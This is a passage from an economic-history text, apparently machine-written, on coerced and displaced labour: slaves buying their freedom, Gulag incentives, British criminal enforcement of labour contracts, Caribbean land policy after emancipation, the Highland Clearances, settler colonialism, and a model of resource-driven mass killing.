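If free people work more willingly, an owner could in principle sell each slave his freedom and share the gain with him. Moes (1960), in a comment on Conrad and Meyer's *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South* published under the same title, argued that American owners could profit from such sales. In 1975, Ronald Findlay formalized the idea in a model in which an owner can spend money on supervision or let the slave keep part of the output as a reward. The slave can save these rewards to buy his freedom.

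Whether the sale works depends on how much cash the slave can earn once he works for himself. The field hand in this table is the worker from the earlier example of slavery and emancipation, who chose easier work once he was free. The example ignores the cost of supervising him because one overseer can watch a whole gang. The craftsman needs close watching as a slave but does much better work when he works for himself.

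| | Field hand | Craftsman |
|---|---|---|
| Output under force | 100 | 70 |
| Upkeep | 20 | 20 |
| Supervision | 0 | 10 |
| Owner keeps | 80 | 40 |
| Output when working for himself | 60 | 110 |
| Subsistence | 20 | 20 |
| Most he could pay each year | 40 | 90 |

The craftsman can buy his freedom. At a return of 8 percent, the 40 a year that the owner earns from him is worth 500. If the craftsman pays 50 a year for the right to work on his own account and saves another 40, he can pay the 500 after twelve and a half years. Over that time, the owner receives 10 a year more than before.

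The field hand cannot buy his freedom, although he would gain far more from it. Freedom is worth 230 a year to him, but only 40 of that is extra income. The other 190 is relief from suffering, which is worth nothing to the owner. If he handed over all 40, he would still be 190 better off, but the owner would get 40 a year instead of 80. If the gang work were twice as brutal, he would value his freedom more but still could not pay more than 40 a year for it.

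He could offer 80 a year only by producing 100 again, which means going back to the gang's pace. Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, proved this for an owner who can police slaves at no cost. Such an owner already takes everything above what the slave needs in order to work, so a slave who borrowed the money to buy his freedom would have to work exactly as hard as before to repay the loan.

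In practice, policing slaves was expensive, so some owners gained by selling slaves their freedom. Barzel points out that some skilled American slaves bought their freedom within a decade. If their owners had already been extracting as much as they could, paying the price would have taken a whole working life. Other slaves found their own work and paid their owner a yearly fee. They remained legally enslaved, which made the fee easier to collect. Most slaves offered this arrangement accepted it eagerly.

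Ordinary plantation hands almost never bought their freedom. Moes cited two planters who allowed it, but Fenoaltea traced both reports to one man, John McDonogh, who ran a brickyard and a building firm with skilled craftsmen. McDonogh also turned down $5,000 for a man whose freedom he had priced at $600, which looks more like charity than business.

An owner might refuse to sell slaves their freedom even at a profit, because slaves who expected to buy themselves had a reason to make themselves less valuable. The travel writer Frederick Law Olmsted described an estate's executor who thought one of its slaves should earn $150 a year. In one year the man brought in $18 and cost $45 in medical bills. The executor gave up and offered him his freedom for about $400. The man worked overtime in a tobacco factory, got some help from a free brother, and soon paid in full. An owner could discourage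 this tactic by announcing that he would never sell anyone their freedom, but he would then lose the profitable sales too.

Other slaveholders also had reasons to object. Runaways could hide more easily in areas with more free Black people, so each sale raised the neighbors' enforcement costs. Public opinion, and often state law, discouraged manumission.

### Work norms, food and time in the Soviet camps

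The Gulag, the Soviet interior ministry's agency for running labor camps and colonies, held about 2.5 million people by the early 1950s. Paul Gregory's *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag* puts Gulag labor at about 2 percent of Soviet workers but about a fifth of construction workers. The government sent many prisoners to the far north and east, where free workers would have demanded high pay. Prisoners mostly did hard, unskilled work in construction, mining and logging. Khlevnyuk's *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953* calls this work the essence of Stalin's forced-labor economy. Fenoaltea's model implies that force should work well in such jobs.

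Each prisoner had a norm, a set amount of work to finish, and his food depended on it. According to Borodkin and Ertz's *Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG*, prisoners who exceeded the norm got better rations and those who fell short got less. The best workers might also get boots, better housing or the right to eat first. Camps often based rations on the output of a whole brigade, so its members had a reason to push one another.

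The food scale motivated hungry people at little cost, but it could destroy the workforce. A prisoner who missed the norm ate less, grew weaker and was more likely to miss it again, and many prisoners were already close to starvation. In 1942 and 1943, about a quarter of all camp prisoners died each year. Borodkin and Ertz report in *Coercion versus Motivation* that the rate averaged 5.5 percent at Norilsk, an Arctic nickel complex that had a high priority and selected healthier prisoners.

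Camps could also reward prisoners with earlier release. At some periods they took two days or more off a sentence for each day a prisoner beat the norm. Ertz (2005), in *Trading Effort for Freedom*, treats these workday credits as a way to raise productivity in a system that already had massive powers of coercion. Prisoners earned the credits through extra effort, so they avoided the need for cash that kept field hands from buying their freedom. But the camps lost their best workers first. At two days off for each such day, someone with nine years to serve who always beat the norm would leave after three.

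Cash was less important before 1950. Prisoners who met their norms might earn a bonus of 1.5 to 2 rubles a day, but managers under pressure to reduce costs found the bonuses easy to cut. At Norilsk, managers took 400 grams of bread out of the basic ration and gave it back as "bonus bread" in place of money.

### What the government could not control

The Soviet state controlled exit more completely than Russian landlords had. In 1950 Norilsk had 25,000 officially free workers, but about 20,000 of them were former convicts, exiles or special settlers, and many could not leave the area. The state also wrote the criminal law and could impose a second sentence when the first ended.

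The Soviet government had power over the prisoners but much less control over information, and it could not rely on reports from the people who ran the camps. Prisoners faked work, a practice called *tufta*. Norilsk records also mention inflated output figures. The Gulag's central administration wanted prisoners fit enough to fulfill its plans, but its inspectors kept finding local managers who were cruel or indifferent.

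Officials eventually concluded that the existing incentives were too weak. In January 1948 one manager complained that output was falling because prisoners no longer received extra hot meals for beating their work quotas. The interior minister, Sergei Kruglov, told the government in early 1949 that wages would make prisoners work harder and let them buy food that would improve their health. In 1950 the ministry introduced wages in most camps, paying reduced civilian rates minus the cost of food and clothing.

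### Whether the camps paid

Although prisoners were cheap to feed, they were expensive to guard. Gregory's figures show one guard for every eighteen prisoners in 1941 and one for every ten in 1953, although some of the guards were prisoners themselves. Gregory writes elsewhere that the Gulag employed 446,000 people when Stalin died, more than half of them in the armed guard.

The savings depended on location. A deputy minister, Vasily Chernyshev, calculated in 1948 that Dalstroi, the organization that mined gold in the far northeast, would have paid 300 million rubles more if its prisoners had earned civilian wages. Free workers who signed three-year contracts at Norilsk received double pay, with further increases and long paid holidays. In easier regions, prisoners could cost more than free workers. Kruglov reported that civilian ministries paid much more for hired prisoners than for ordinary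 workers, because small groups scattered among civilians needed so many guards. He wanted to stop hiring them out except in the north and east. The landowner on the grain farm faced the same trade-off.

These memos compare costs, but output per worker is harder to compare. At Norilsk, prisoners got the heaviest jobs, mainly in construction, while free workers were concentrated in production and held most of the engineering posts. If a free worker produced more, the job or the equipment might explain it. Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag* does report repeated statements in the Gulag's own files that the system as a whole cost more than it produced.

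The state may still have gained from the camps in a way their accounts did not record. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) argues that fear of imprisonment disciplined workers outside the camps and let the government pay them less. The argument comes from reinterpreting a model of wages in Western economies, so it shows how such a gain could arise but not that it covered the camps' losses.

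### Why so many people were prisoners

Profit explains how the camps used prisoners better than it explains why people were imprisoned. Gregory attributes the influx of prisoners to the forced collectivization of farming, the Great Terror of the late 1930s, harsh labor laws and the imprisonment of returning prisoners of war. The Gulag's planners did not foresee these increases. In their plan for 1938 to 1942, they projected fewer prisoners just as the victims of the Terror began to arrive.

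Releases could be political too. In 1945 Stalin granted an amnesty over the objections of camp officials, even though it badly hurt the camp system (Alexopoulos 2017, *Amnesty 1945*). *Forced Labour in Noril'sk* (Ertz 2007) argues that officials there and throughout the system treated prisoners primarily as an economic resource. Both accounts can be right, because political decisions filled the camps, and officials with production targets then tried to get as much work as possible out of whoever arrived.

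By the late 1940s the interior ministry was looking for a cheaper form of coercion. In 1951 a deputy minister, Stepan Mamulov, proposed turning nearly 70 percent of prisoners into exiles, who would work on the ministry's projects in remote regions under ordinary labor law but for lower wages. He expected this to save the state 8 billion rubles a year on supporting prisoners, improve their work and leave more guards for dangerous criminals. Tikhonov found no moral motive in the discussion. The head of the Gulag objected that the change would disrupt production and require heavy investment, and that exile should remain a reward for hard work. The ministry rejected the plan.

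Stalin died on March 5, 1953. On March 26 the new interior minister, Lavrenty Beria, proposed an amnesty, and within about three months the government had released about 1.5 million people, around 60 percent of all prisoners. Tikhonov argues that Beria used Mamulov's list, because the mix of crimes in the two plans was almost identical. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, since any plan to release the less dangerous offenders would have covered many of the same people. But three weeks was little time to plan such a large release, and the ministry already had a proposal on file that it could not carry out while Stalin was alive.

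## Britain and its sugar colonies, where legally free workers were coerced

In Victorian Britain nobody owned workers, and people could turn down a job, but until 1875 a worker who quit before the contract ended committed a crime, and the employer could have him jailed. Steinfeld (2001), in *Coercion, Contract, and Free Labor in the Nineteenth Century*, argues that modern free wage labor appeared only late in the century, after reformers had limited the remedies employers could use against workers who broke their contracts. After planters in Britain's Caribbean colonies lost their slaves in 1838, they used courts, taxes and land policy to keep the same people on the plantations. In both places, economists can observe how coercion responded as prices and workers' alternatives changed over time, which they can't do with the Bohemian tax register because it covers a single year.

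### Prison for leaving a job

The labor laws that followed the Black Death made most people work at set wages, and the Master and Servant Acts descended from them. In the eighteenth century Parliament extended the criminal enforcement of labor contracts to one trade after another, including tailors in 1720 and shoemakers in 1722. The 1823 act was broad enough to cover most manual wage workers.

*Coercive contract enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) examines how employers used these laws. Its web appendix sorts several hundred cases from 60 districts between 1867 and 1874 by the reason for prosecution. In the median district, about 70 percent of the cases were against workers who left early. More than half the districts had no cases for poor work, and very few had any against strikers.

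About 10 percent of prosecutions in England and Wales between 1858 and 1875 ended directly in prison or a whipping, and about 20 percent in a fine. Most of the others ended in an order to return to work or another fairly mild outcome. But the law was harsher than these figures suggest. Workers who could not pay their fines could also go to prison. An employer who was short of workers wanted a man back at work more than in jail, and the threat of jail helped bring him back.

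In 1866 the courts ruled that a worker who had been imprisoned for leaving his job was still bound by his contract. The case concerned a man who had signed on for two years, left, served his sentence and refused to go back because he believed the sentence had ended the contract. The judges held that magistrates could convict him again.

The ruling mattered because a worker might otherwise have gained by serving one prison sentence to get out of his contract. Suppose he earns 20 shillings a week, could earn 30 elsewhere, and has 78 weeks left on his contract. If 13 weeks in prison cancelled the contract, he would lose 260 shillings in pay and then earn an extra 650 over the remaining 65 weeks. If magistrates can keep sending him back to prison, he may never get to take the better job. In an 1874 case, a metalworker who had signed for five years paid his employers more than £11 in compensation,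 later served three months in prison, and then had to pay almost £12 more because he still would not return.

Workers also objected to the magistrates who judged them. In 1844 a potters' newspaper complained that manufacturers held nearly all the seats. In 1866 a parliamentary inquiry acknowledged that the proceedings were unequal, especially in mining.

### Prosecutions in good times

Naidu and Yuchtman tested whether employers prosecuted more workers when labor was in demand. They compared yearly prosecutions in 219 districts from 1858 to 1875 with prices in textiles, iron and coal. When coal became more expensive, for instance, mine owners wanted more workers, so prosecutions should have risen in coal counties relative to other counties in the same year. Prosecutions rose with labor demand in all three industries.

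Prosecutions did not predict later prices, so they probably did not drive them. In coal, prosecutions were also higher when the price had been low the year before. Naidu and Yuchtman suggest that miners had signed long contracts at poor wages that year and tried to leave once the market recovered.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a boom increases coercion by raising prices but reduces it by improving workers' alternatives. The British figures do not show clearly which effect was stronger, because they count how often employers took workers to court. If penalties stay the same and rival employers offer more, more workers will try to leave and more will be prosecuted.

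The link between booms and prosecutions is also less secure than it first looked. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original tables and then varied the method. The results held up in half of their checks. The results were sensitive to a comparison with prosecutions for other offenses, which matters because a boom might have filled the courts with cases of every kind, and to allowing for separate changes in each region each year. The regional test is demanding because the industries clustered in particular regions, but the link still looks probable rather than established.

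Parliament made breach of contract a civil matter in 1875. Over the next fifteen years, wages rose more in counties where prosecutions had been common, and they also followed demand more closely.

### Why workers signed

Naidu and Yuchtman think workers agreed to these contracts as insurance against bad years, even if the contracts held wages down.

Suppose the market wage is 30 shillings a week in a good year and 14 in a bad one, and each is equally likely, so the average is 22. An employer offers 20 every year. Someone with no savings may accept 2 shillings a week less on average in return for a steady income, since 14 shillings might not feed a family. In a good year, though, he can gain 10 shillings a week by leaving. If nothing stops him, the employer loses his workers in good years and overpays them by 6 shillings in bad ones, so he won't offer the contract. The employer can't rely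 on suing for damages either, because the worker has no money. The threat of prison makes the worker's promise to stay believable.

This fits what happened after 1875, when workers could no longer make that promise and wages rose but became less steady. However, plain coercion would also have kept wages low and stopped workers from benefiting from booms, so the change in wages fits both explanations.

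Organized workers did not seem to value the arrangement. When Parliament considered extending the law in 1844, they held dozens of meetings and sent petitions against the bill, which failed. The arrangement also insured a worker only if his employer kept paying 20 shillings in a bad year, and he could hardly count on magistrates who were employers themselves to enforce that. If every employer nearby offered the same terms, signing shows only that a worker preferred the job to having none, though some may well have wanted a steady wage enough to accept the penalty.

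### Closing off the land after emancipation

When Britain freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies on August 1, 1838, planters in most colonies expected ruin, because former slaves could farm for themselves in the hills, on abandoned estates or on state-owned Crown land. In Barbados and Antigua, planters owned nearly all the land, so they expected emancipation to change little.

In many colonies, half or more of the former slaves had left the plantations by early autumn. Wages rose sharply and stayed high until about 1845, but by 1848 they had fallen to their pre-emancipation level. Dippel and colleagues attribute the fall to planters' use of laws, courts and police. Parliament had abolished slavery, so the planters concentrated on the other element in Domar's theory, free land.

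They used four main methods:

- **Housing.** Former slaves believed that their cottages and garden plots now belonged to them. Planters treated both as security for a year's work. If someone left in mid-season, or refused the long hours of the harvest, when the working week could reach 90 hours, the planter evicted the family and destroyed its crops.
- **Land sales and taxes.** Colonial governments kept Crown land off the market, overpriced it or sold it only in large lots. In Trinidad the Crown owned 83 percent of the land. Authorities also stopped people from pooling their money to buy and divide a plantation. A small plot often paid more tax than a large estate, and after 1869 Jamaica's government repossessed 18,000 acres of small farms for unpaid taxes.
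- **Trespass laws.** Jamaica had about 10,000 squatters by 1844. Magistrates, many of them former plantation overseers, treated trespass as theft, so a person could go to jail for setting foot on an abandoned estate.
- **Migration.** Trinidad, Guyana and Jamaica paid to bring in workers from India under fixed-term contracts, and many colonies restricted emigration.

Enforcement sometimes led to bloodshed. In 1865 a crowd gathered at the courthouse in Morant Bay, Jamaica, over a villager who had grazed animals on an abandoned estate. The violence spread across the island, and about 600 people died.

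Planters had no general agreement to hold wages down. They often bargained separately with their workers, who did go on strike. The planters' power came mainly from government, as the Russian servitors' power had.

### How cheaper sugar left wages unchanged

The price of sugar fell by about three-quarters between 1838 and 1913, mainly because of competition from other cane growers and European beet sugar. Across the 14 colonies Dippel and colleagues studied, wages were unrelated to sugar prices over the period, even though the fall in prices made plantation work worth less and so should have lowered wages.

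Their explanation is that cheap sugar also weakened the planters. In their model, planter and worker divide the value of the sugar the worker produces, and the wage depends on what the worker could get elsewhere:

wage = (1 − *θ*) × value of sugar + *θ* × worker's best alternative

Here *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures the planter's bargaining strength. When *θ* is one half, the wage is midway between the two values. The figures below are hypothetical.

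| | High price, land closed | Low price, land closed | Low price, land open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one worker's sugar | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Worker's best alternative | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Wage | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Planter keeps, before enforcement cost | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The fall in price takes 15 off the wage, and access to land puts 15 back.

Barbados and the Virgin Islands followed these two paths. Barbados was ideal for sugar, which still made up 85 percent of its exports thirty years after emancipation. Hurricanes wrecked the Virgin Islands' plantations, and many planters abandoned their land. Those who stayed could not stop former slaves from raising livestock on small plots. Within 20 years, wages in the Virgin Islands had risen about 2.7-fold relative to those in Barbados, even though demand for plantation workers had collapsed.

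To separate the effect of the sugar price from that of planters' power, Dippel and colleagues compared all 14 colonies, which faced the same London sugar price but whose sugar industries declined at different rates. They measured planters' power by sugar's share of a colony's exports, and coercion by the number of people jailed each year per head of population. Wages fell when the sugar price fell and rose when planters lost power. The jailing rate fell when planters lost power, but the sugar price had no clear separate effect on it.

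They then calculated what these relationships implied for 1838 to 1913. The wage figures are in log points, which are close to percentages. For example, 0.20 is a rise of about 22 percent.

| Sugar's role in exports by 1913 | Effect of lower price on wages | Effect of weaker planters on wages | Net change in wages | Change in jailing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still dominant | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
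| Down by about half | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 | −29% |
| Gone | −0.24 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −54% |

Planters could influence how fast sugar declined, for example by buying machinery or bringing in workers from India. Dippel and colleagues therefore also used hurricanes and how much of each colony's land suited sugar to predict the decline. The results were almost the same.

The jailing rate is a rough measure of coercion because it misses evictions, taxes and restrictions on land sales. It also covers all offenses, although in Grenada two-thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 involved the kinds of coercion described above. A colony that had lost its sugar income may have jailed fewer people because it had less money for police. Abandoned estates would also have given people somewhere to farm even if the planters had kept all their influence. Dippel and colleagues find that reduced coercion of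 small farmers statistically explains most of the wage increase, but they probably cannot fully separate the effect of planters losing influence from the effect of land being abandoned. In both cases, workers' pay rose because they could make a better living away from the plantation.

### When employers would have preferred to bid

British employers and Caribbean planters both paid wages to legally free people, and both gained from laws that kept those people from taking better offers. As on the grain farm, whether they would have done better by bidding openly for workers depended on the cost of enforcement and how much output they lost through coercion. Neither study measures output per worker.

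In Britain, public courts and jails bore much of the cost of coercing workers, so coercion was cheap for employers. A fast-growing firm might have gained from being free to hire away its rivals' workers, but a firm that already had many workers under contract had more to lose if rivals could do the same. Employers would have found the law less useful if they had paid for the jails themselves, or if independent magistrates had heard the cases.

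Planters pay more of the cost in Dippel and colleagues' model, where a tax on them funds the policing of land. In the example above, closing the land saves a planter 15 per worker whatever the price of sugar. Suppose 100 planters employ one worker each, and keeping people off the land costs 1,000 in total. Each planter pays 10 to save 15. If low sugar prices drive out half the planters, the rest have to pay 20 each for the same patrols and would do better to open the land and bid for workers. In practice the total cost would also rise, because the departing planters would leave more empty land to guard.

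Something like this happened in Jamaica. As plantations closed across the island, the number of small farms owned by their occupants rose from about 2,000 in 1838 to 50,000 in 1860 and 112,000 in 1890. By the middle of the century, the planters' party had also lost its majority in the legislature to a party of merchants and professionals, many of whom made their living serving small farmers. Planters in Barbados had much less empty land to guard, because they kept growing sugar on nearly all the land there.

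## The Scottish Highlands and settler colonies, where land was wanted and its people were not

Caribbean planters kept people off the land mainly to make them work on plantations. In the Scottish Highlands, landlords evicted tenants because they wanted the land for other uses. Most of these evictions, known as the Highland Clearances, happened between about 1780 and 1855. Around 1800, Highland landlords pressed Parliament to make emigration harder, but they changed their minds as their tenants' work lost its value, and after about 1820 many hoped the tenants would leave the country.

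### Why landlords first wanted people to stay

In 1800 a Highland landlord gained from having many tenants, because they paid rent and filled the regiments that landlords raised for the wars with France. Richards (2007), in *Debating the Highland Clearances*, quotes Alexander Macdonnell of Glengarry, who resolved in 1794 to evict any small tenant who refused to enlist for him.

On the west coast and in the islands, tenants also made kelp, a seaweed ash which glassmakers used as a source of soda. They cut the weed from the rocks, dried it and burned it, and the landlord sold the ash in the south. A ton fetched £1.25 in the middle of the eighteenth century and £16 to £20 between 1806 and 1810, when war had cut off foreign supplies.

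Making kelp took many workers and almost no farmland. Inland, sheep farmers from the south offered high rents for empty pasture. Landlords could profit from both by moving families from the valleys to small coastal plots called crofts, where they would have to live partly by kelp or fishing. The need for workers gave landlords a reason to keep people on the estate, but not on the land they had been farming. The largest scheme was in Sutherland, where the countess and her husband owned more than a million acres. After 1810 their managers set out to move most of 15,000 people to the coast.

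Many Highlanders preferred to go to America. One official counted 23 ships that carried about 5,400 of them there between 1801 and 1803. Landlords lobbied against emigration, and in June 1803 Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act, which protected passengers by requiring better food and conditions on emigrant ships. The act also made the crossing much more expensive, which suited landlords who wanted to keep their tenants. The government also paid for a canal across the Highlands, partly to provide work at home.

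Richards finds that until about 1813 nearly every landlord opposed emigration. The Earl of Selkirk, who organized settlements in Canada, was an exception. He argued that the Highlands could not support their people once farming was modernized, and other landowners attacked him for it.

### How falling prices changed the calculation

Peace brought back foreign competition, and in the 1820s British factories began making cheap soda from salt on a large scale. Richards gives these prices, with wool as an average over the surrounding years:

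| Date | Kelp (£ per ton) | Cheviot wool (pence per pound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1780s | 6 | 4.9 |
| 1790s | 9–10 | 8.7 |
| 1806–10 | 16–20 | no figure |
| 1820 | 8–11 | 11.6 |
| 1825 | 7 | 6.6 |
| 1830 | 4.83 | 6.3 |
| 1835 | 3 | 9.8 |
| 1840 | 2.50–4 | 8.7 |

Wool also lost almost half its value in the 1820s, so a boom in sheep cannot explain the evictions of that decade. By 1835 wool had recovered to twice its 1780s price, while kelp had not recovered and sold for half its 1780s price.

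A made-up estate shows how this could affect a landlord's choice. Each of its 100 families pays £3 in rent and makes two tons of kelp a year. The landlord pays them £3 a ton and spends £2 a ton on shipping. A sheep farmer offers £600 a year for the whole estate, provided it is empty.

With kelp at £18, the landlord makes £2,600 from it and £300 from rents, so he has no reason to rent to the sheep farmer. With kelp at £5, he makes only the £300 from rents. Sheep become more profitable for him once the price of kelp drops below £6.50. He can even afford to pay for the families' passage. If it costs £15 a family, or £1,500 in all, the extra £300 a year from sheep repays him in five years, and sooner if he would otherwise have had to feed the families through a famine.

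Real landlords reasoned much like this. When a parliamentary committee looked into emigration in 1825 and 1826, Highland landowners and their agents generally told it that emigration was the only practical remedy for poverty and overcrowding.

### What happened on Harris and Arran

On the island of Harris, Lord Dunmore had 440 crofter families as direct tenants, and another 2,300 people lived there without holding land from him. The population had grown by 48 percent since 1801, the kelp income had gone, and most people were in debt. Dunmore had fed them through the famine of 1836 and 1837 and expected to recover less than a third of the cost. His only profitable tenant was a sheep farmer, who refused to renew his lease unless he also got the crofters' land at Borve.

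Dunmore gave the people of Borve three years' notice to leave. He offered them free passage to Canada, cancelled their arrears and promised a fair price for their cattle. The old and infirm could have land elsewhere on the island. The people first accepted and then refused to go, so his agents called in troops. Most likely because they resisted, the crofters stayed another year before they moved, and they again turned down the passage. Later they asked Dunmore to renew the offer, and more than 600 left for Canada.

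Dunmore paid the crofters to leave on terms that were generous for the period, but they had no right to refuse.

The landlord of Arran, an island farther south, cleared 1,500 people, a fifth of the population, in 1828 and 1829. He had always opposed emigration, but kelp and cattle prices had dropped, and the loss of his tenants' earnings was enough to change his mind. He also wanted to replace shared farming with larger single farms, though sheep had little to do with the decision. Many of the tenants stayed on the island in the end.

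Nobody has a reliable total for the Clearances, because many removals were small and left few records, and families often resettled nearby. On Lewis alone, the landlord's agents issued about 2,300 eviction notices between 1780 and 1832. The results are easier to see in land use. By about 1840, large sheep farms occupied 85 percent of Sutherland, around 60 percent of Inverness-shire and of Ross and Cromarty, and 35 percent of Argyll. When sheep farming came to the Assynt district of Sutherland, some rents rose by 400 percent.

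### Whether landlords had a choice

Historians still argue about how much blame the landlords deserve. James Hunter argues that they destroyed whole communities to pay for a fashionable way of life. Michael Fry replies that they were no greedier than landlords elsewhere, that the Highland population rose during the Clearances, and that many emigrants left on their own initiative.

Fry is right that the Highland population kept growing until 1851. But this doesn't show that evictions were rare, because a family evicted from a valley and moved to a croft on the coast still counted as part of that population.

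Landlords often blamed overpopulation, and many admired the economist Robert Malthus, who taught that population tends to outgrow the food supply. The figures only partly support them. Between 1811 and 1820, the population of the eight Highland counties grew by about 1 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent in the rest of Scotland. In the 1840s it hardly grew at all, while the rest of Scotland grew by 1.2 percent a year. These figures leave out people who had already moved away, so births may have exceeded deaths by more than the growth rates suggest. Even so, the rest of Scotland absorbed faster growth because its towns and factories needed workers, while the Highlands had too many people for the work that was left. Landlords had also helped to crowd the coasts when kelp was profitable.

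The hunger was real, and some landlords spent heavily on relief. But Richards thinks landlords usually removed poor tenants because sheep farmers offered rents the tenants could not match, rather than to save them from famine. He also notes that people left the region whatever policy their landlord followed. This suggests that many would have left anyway, but a landlord could still make them leave when it suited him rather than them.

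Whether clearance counts as expropriation depends on whether one recognizes customary rights as well as legal ones. Under the Highland tradition of *dùthchas*, a chief held the land in trust and owed his people secure possession of it. The historian Allan Macinnes argues that chiefs had begun to replace this trust with private ownership long before the sheep arrived. By 1800 the law recognized only the landlord's title, so landlords could legally evict most tenants without compensation.

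### Colonies that used native labor and colonies that took native land

European conquerors overseas also differed in what they wanted from the people they found. In Mexico and Peru, Spaniards took over densely populated farming societies that already paid tribute to native rulers. The Spanish crown rewarded conquistadors with *encomiendas*, which gave them the right to collect tribute and labor from the people of a district but did not give them the land. From 1573 the *mita*, a labor draft, required more than 200 Andean communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica.

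Spaniards who lived on this labor had a reason to leave villages enough land to feed themselves. The crown wanted the villagers as taxpayers, and in 1542 it tried to limit what encomienda holders could demand. But the population collapsed, mostly from European diseases made worse by overwork and disruption. On Hispaniola, where Spaniards first used the encomienda, the native population almost disappeared within about two generations. The colonists raided other islands for captives and then bought enslaved Africans.

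In much of North America and Australia, British settlers wanted land for farms and pasture. The anthropologist Patrick Wolfe built his account of settler colonialism on the difference between wanting land and wanting labor. The essay *world turned outside* says the field that grew from his work holds that settler colonies were organized around eliminating native societies because they sought land rather than labor. Wolfe's idea of elimination included killing, removal to reserves, and policies meant to absorb native people until they no longer formed separate societies.

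Wolfe's *Land, Labor, and Difference* compares African Americans, Native Americans, Afro-Brazilians and Australian Aborigines to show how ideas of race followed from what colonizers wanted from each group. In the United States, white people tended to regard anyone with known African ancestry as Black, which enlarged the group whose labor they exploited. They tended to regard a Native American with some white ancestry as less Indian, which shrank the group with a claim to land. Labor can't explain all of this difference, because several states wrote the strictest rule about African ancestry into law only in the twentieth century, long after slavery had ended.

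North America's fur trade also supports Wolfe's distinction. Traders had a reason to leave native hunters on their hunting grounds, because they depended on the hunters' knowledge of the country and supply of pelts. Farmers had no such reason, so, as in the Highlands, the same people could be useful to one group of outsiders and an obstacle to the next.

People had often lived on and cultivated the land that settlers called empty. Wolfe points out in *The Settler Complex* that settlers seized land that earlier inhabitants had already made more valuable with crops, orchards and even whole cities. He adds that wilderness is usually a sign that a place has lost its people. The free land in Domar's account of the American North had also belonged to earlier inhabitants.

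### Why a shortage of workers did not protect native people

Settlers who drove people off their land were often still desperate for labor, and they got it by bringing in workers from elsewhere. Virginia's planters brought in indentured servants from England and later enslaved Africans. Britain sent about 160,000 convicts to Australia, and Queensland's sugar planters imported some 60,000 Pacific Islanders. Wolfe himself stresses that settlers depended on other people's work.

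One reason was that native people were hard to keep captive. They knew the country, and many had relatives nearby who would take them in. An African who escaped in Carolina had far fewer places to go. In the decades around 1700, Carolina traders sold thousands of native captives to other colonies, many of them in the Caribbean, while planters in Carolina were buying Africans.

The price of replacing native workers therefore mattered as much as the need for labor. Suppose a native family's work brings a settler 40 a year, but the family can stay only if it keeps its land. An imported worker brings the settler 30 after the cost of buying and transporting that worker. The family's land is worth another 25 to the settler, and driving the family off costs 5.

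| Settler's choice | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Leave the family there and use its work | 40 |
| Take the land, with no replacement worker available | 25 − 5 = 20 |
| Take the land and import a worker | 30 + 25 − 5 = 50 |

If nobody else can do the work, the family is safe. Once the settler can import workers, the family is protected only by the extra value of its labor over theirs, which here is 10 rather than 40. The same would apply to people if an AI could build machines to replace them. The settler would gain even more by taking the land and keeping the family as workers, as Highland landlords did during the kelp boom.

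Cattle station owners in northern Australia relied on Aboriginal stockmen and domestic workers because few white workers would go there. They often paid them little more than rations. Frontier violence had killed many people and the stations had taken the land, but this work let many families stay on or near their own country. In 1966 an arbitration commission ruled that Aboriginal stockmen must receive equal wages, and the ruling took full effect in 1968. Many owners then dismissed their workers, and whole communities had to leave the stations. The ruling was probably not the only cause, since owners were also turning to fences, vehicles and helicopters at the time. Either way, the families had been able to stay only as long as employing them was cheaper than the alternative.

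### Resource wealth, cheap labor and mass killing

Economists have applied similar reasoning to governments that kill part of their own population. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) model mass killing as a choice by a group in conflict with a rival. They predict that it is most likely in countries with large income from natural resources, institutions that constrain how the rulers share that income, low labor productivity, and a population polarized into a few large, opposed groups.

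A simplified example shows how resources and productivity interact. A country has 100 people, 60 in the ruling group and 40 in another. By law, everyone gets an equal share of the country's oil income. The rulers also tax the other group's work. They could kill half of that group, which would cost them 50 in fighting and destruction.

| | Rulers' income if they kill nobody | Rulers' income if they kill 20 people |
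|---|---|---|
| Oil worth 1,000, tax of 4 per worker | 600 + 160 = 760 | 750 + 80 − 50 = 780 |
| Oil worth 1,000, tax of 10 per worker | 600 + 400 = 1,000 | 750 + 200 − 50 = 900 |
| Oil worth 200, tax of 4 per worker | 120 + 160 = 280 | 150 + 80 − 50 = 180 |

The rulers gain by killing only in the first case. Each death leaves more oil money for the survivors, but the rulers lose the taxes that person would have paid. Killing becomes profitable when there is a lot of oil money to share and each person's work is worth little to the rulers.

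If the rulers could keep all the oil money, killing would gain them no more of it and would lose them workers, so their income would fall from 1,160 to 1,030. A sharing rule meant to protect the weaker group can therefore endanger it if the rulers have to obey the rule but are free to reduce the number of people it covers. The example leaves out war, in which the other group might seize power. That risk gives rulers another motive to kill, and it helps explain why polarization matters.

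Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions by comparing countries and then ethnic groups, and report that both comparisons confirm the role of oil, gas, diamonds and the other main factors. In *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016) argue that the model also fits the main features of mass killings in the past fifty years, which were planned by groups in power.

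This is much stronger evidence about which places are at greater risk than about why rulers there killed. Oil-rich countries often also have weak courts, separatist movements and armies that answer to one man. Low labor productivity usually means poverty, which makes civil war more likely for many other reasons. Comparing ethnic groups helps rule out differences between countries as an explanation, but groups can still differ in their politics and in their history with the government. Mass killings are rare, so a few cases can strongly affect the estimates. Some governments have also killed people whose work they could have used, which a calculation of income alone can't explain.

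The kind of resource matters too, because the danger in the model comes from income that rulers can collect without the local people's help. Silver made Potosí one of the richest places in the world, but mining it took thousands of Andean workers, and the Spanish put great effort into keeping them coming. A modern oil field needs few workers, and a company can fly them in.

### What slowed or stopped removals

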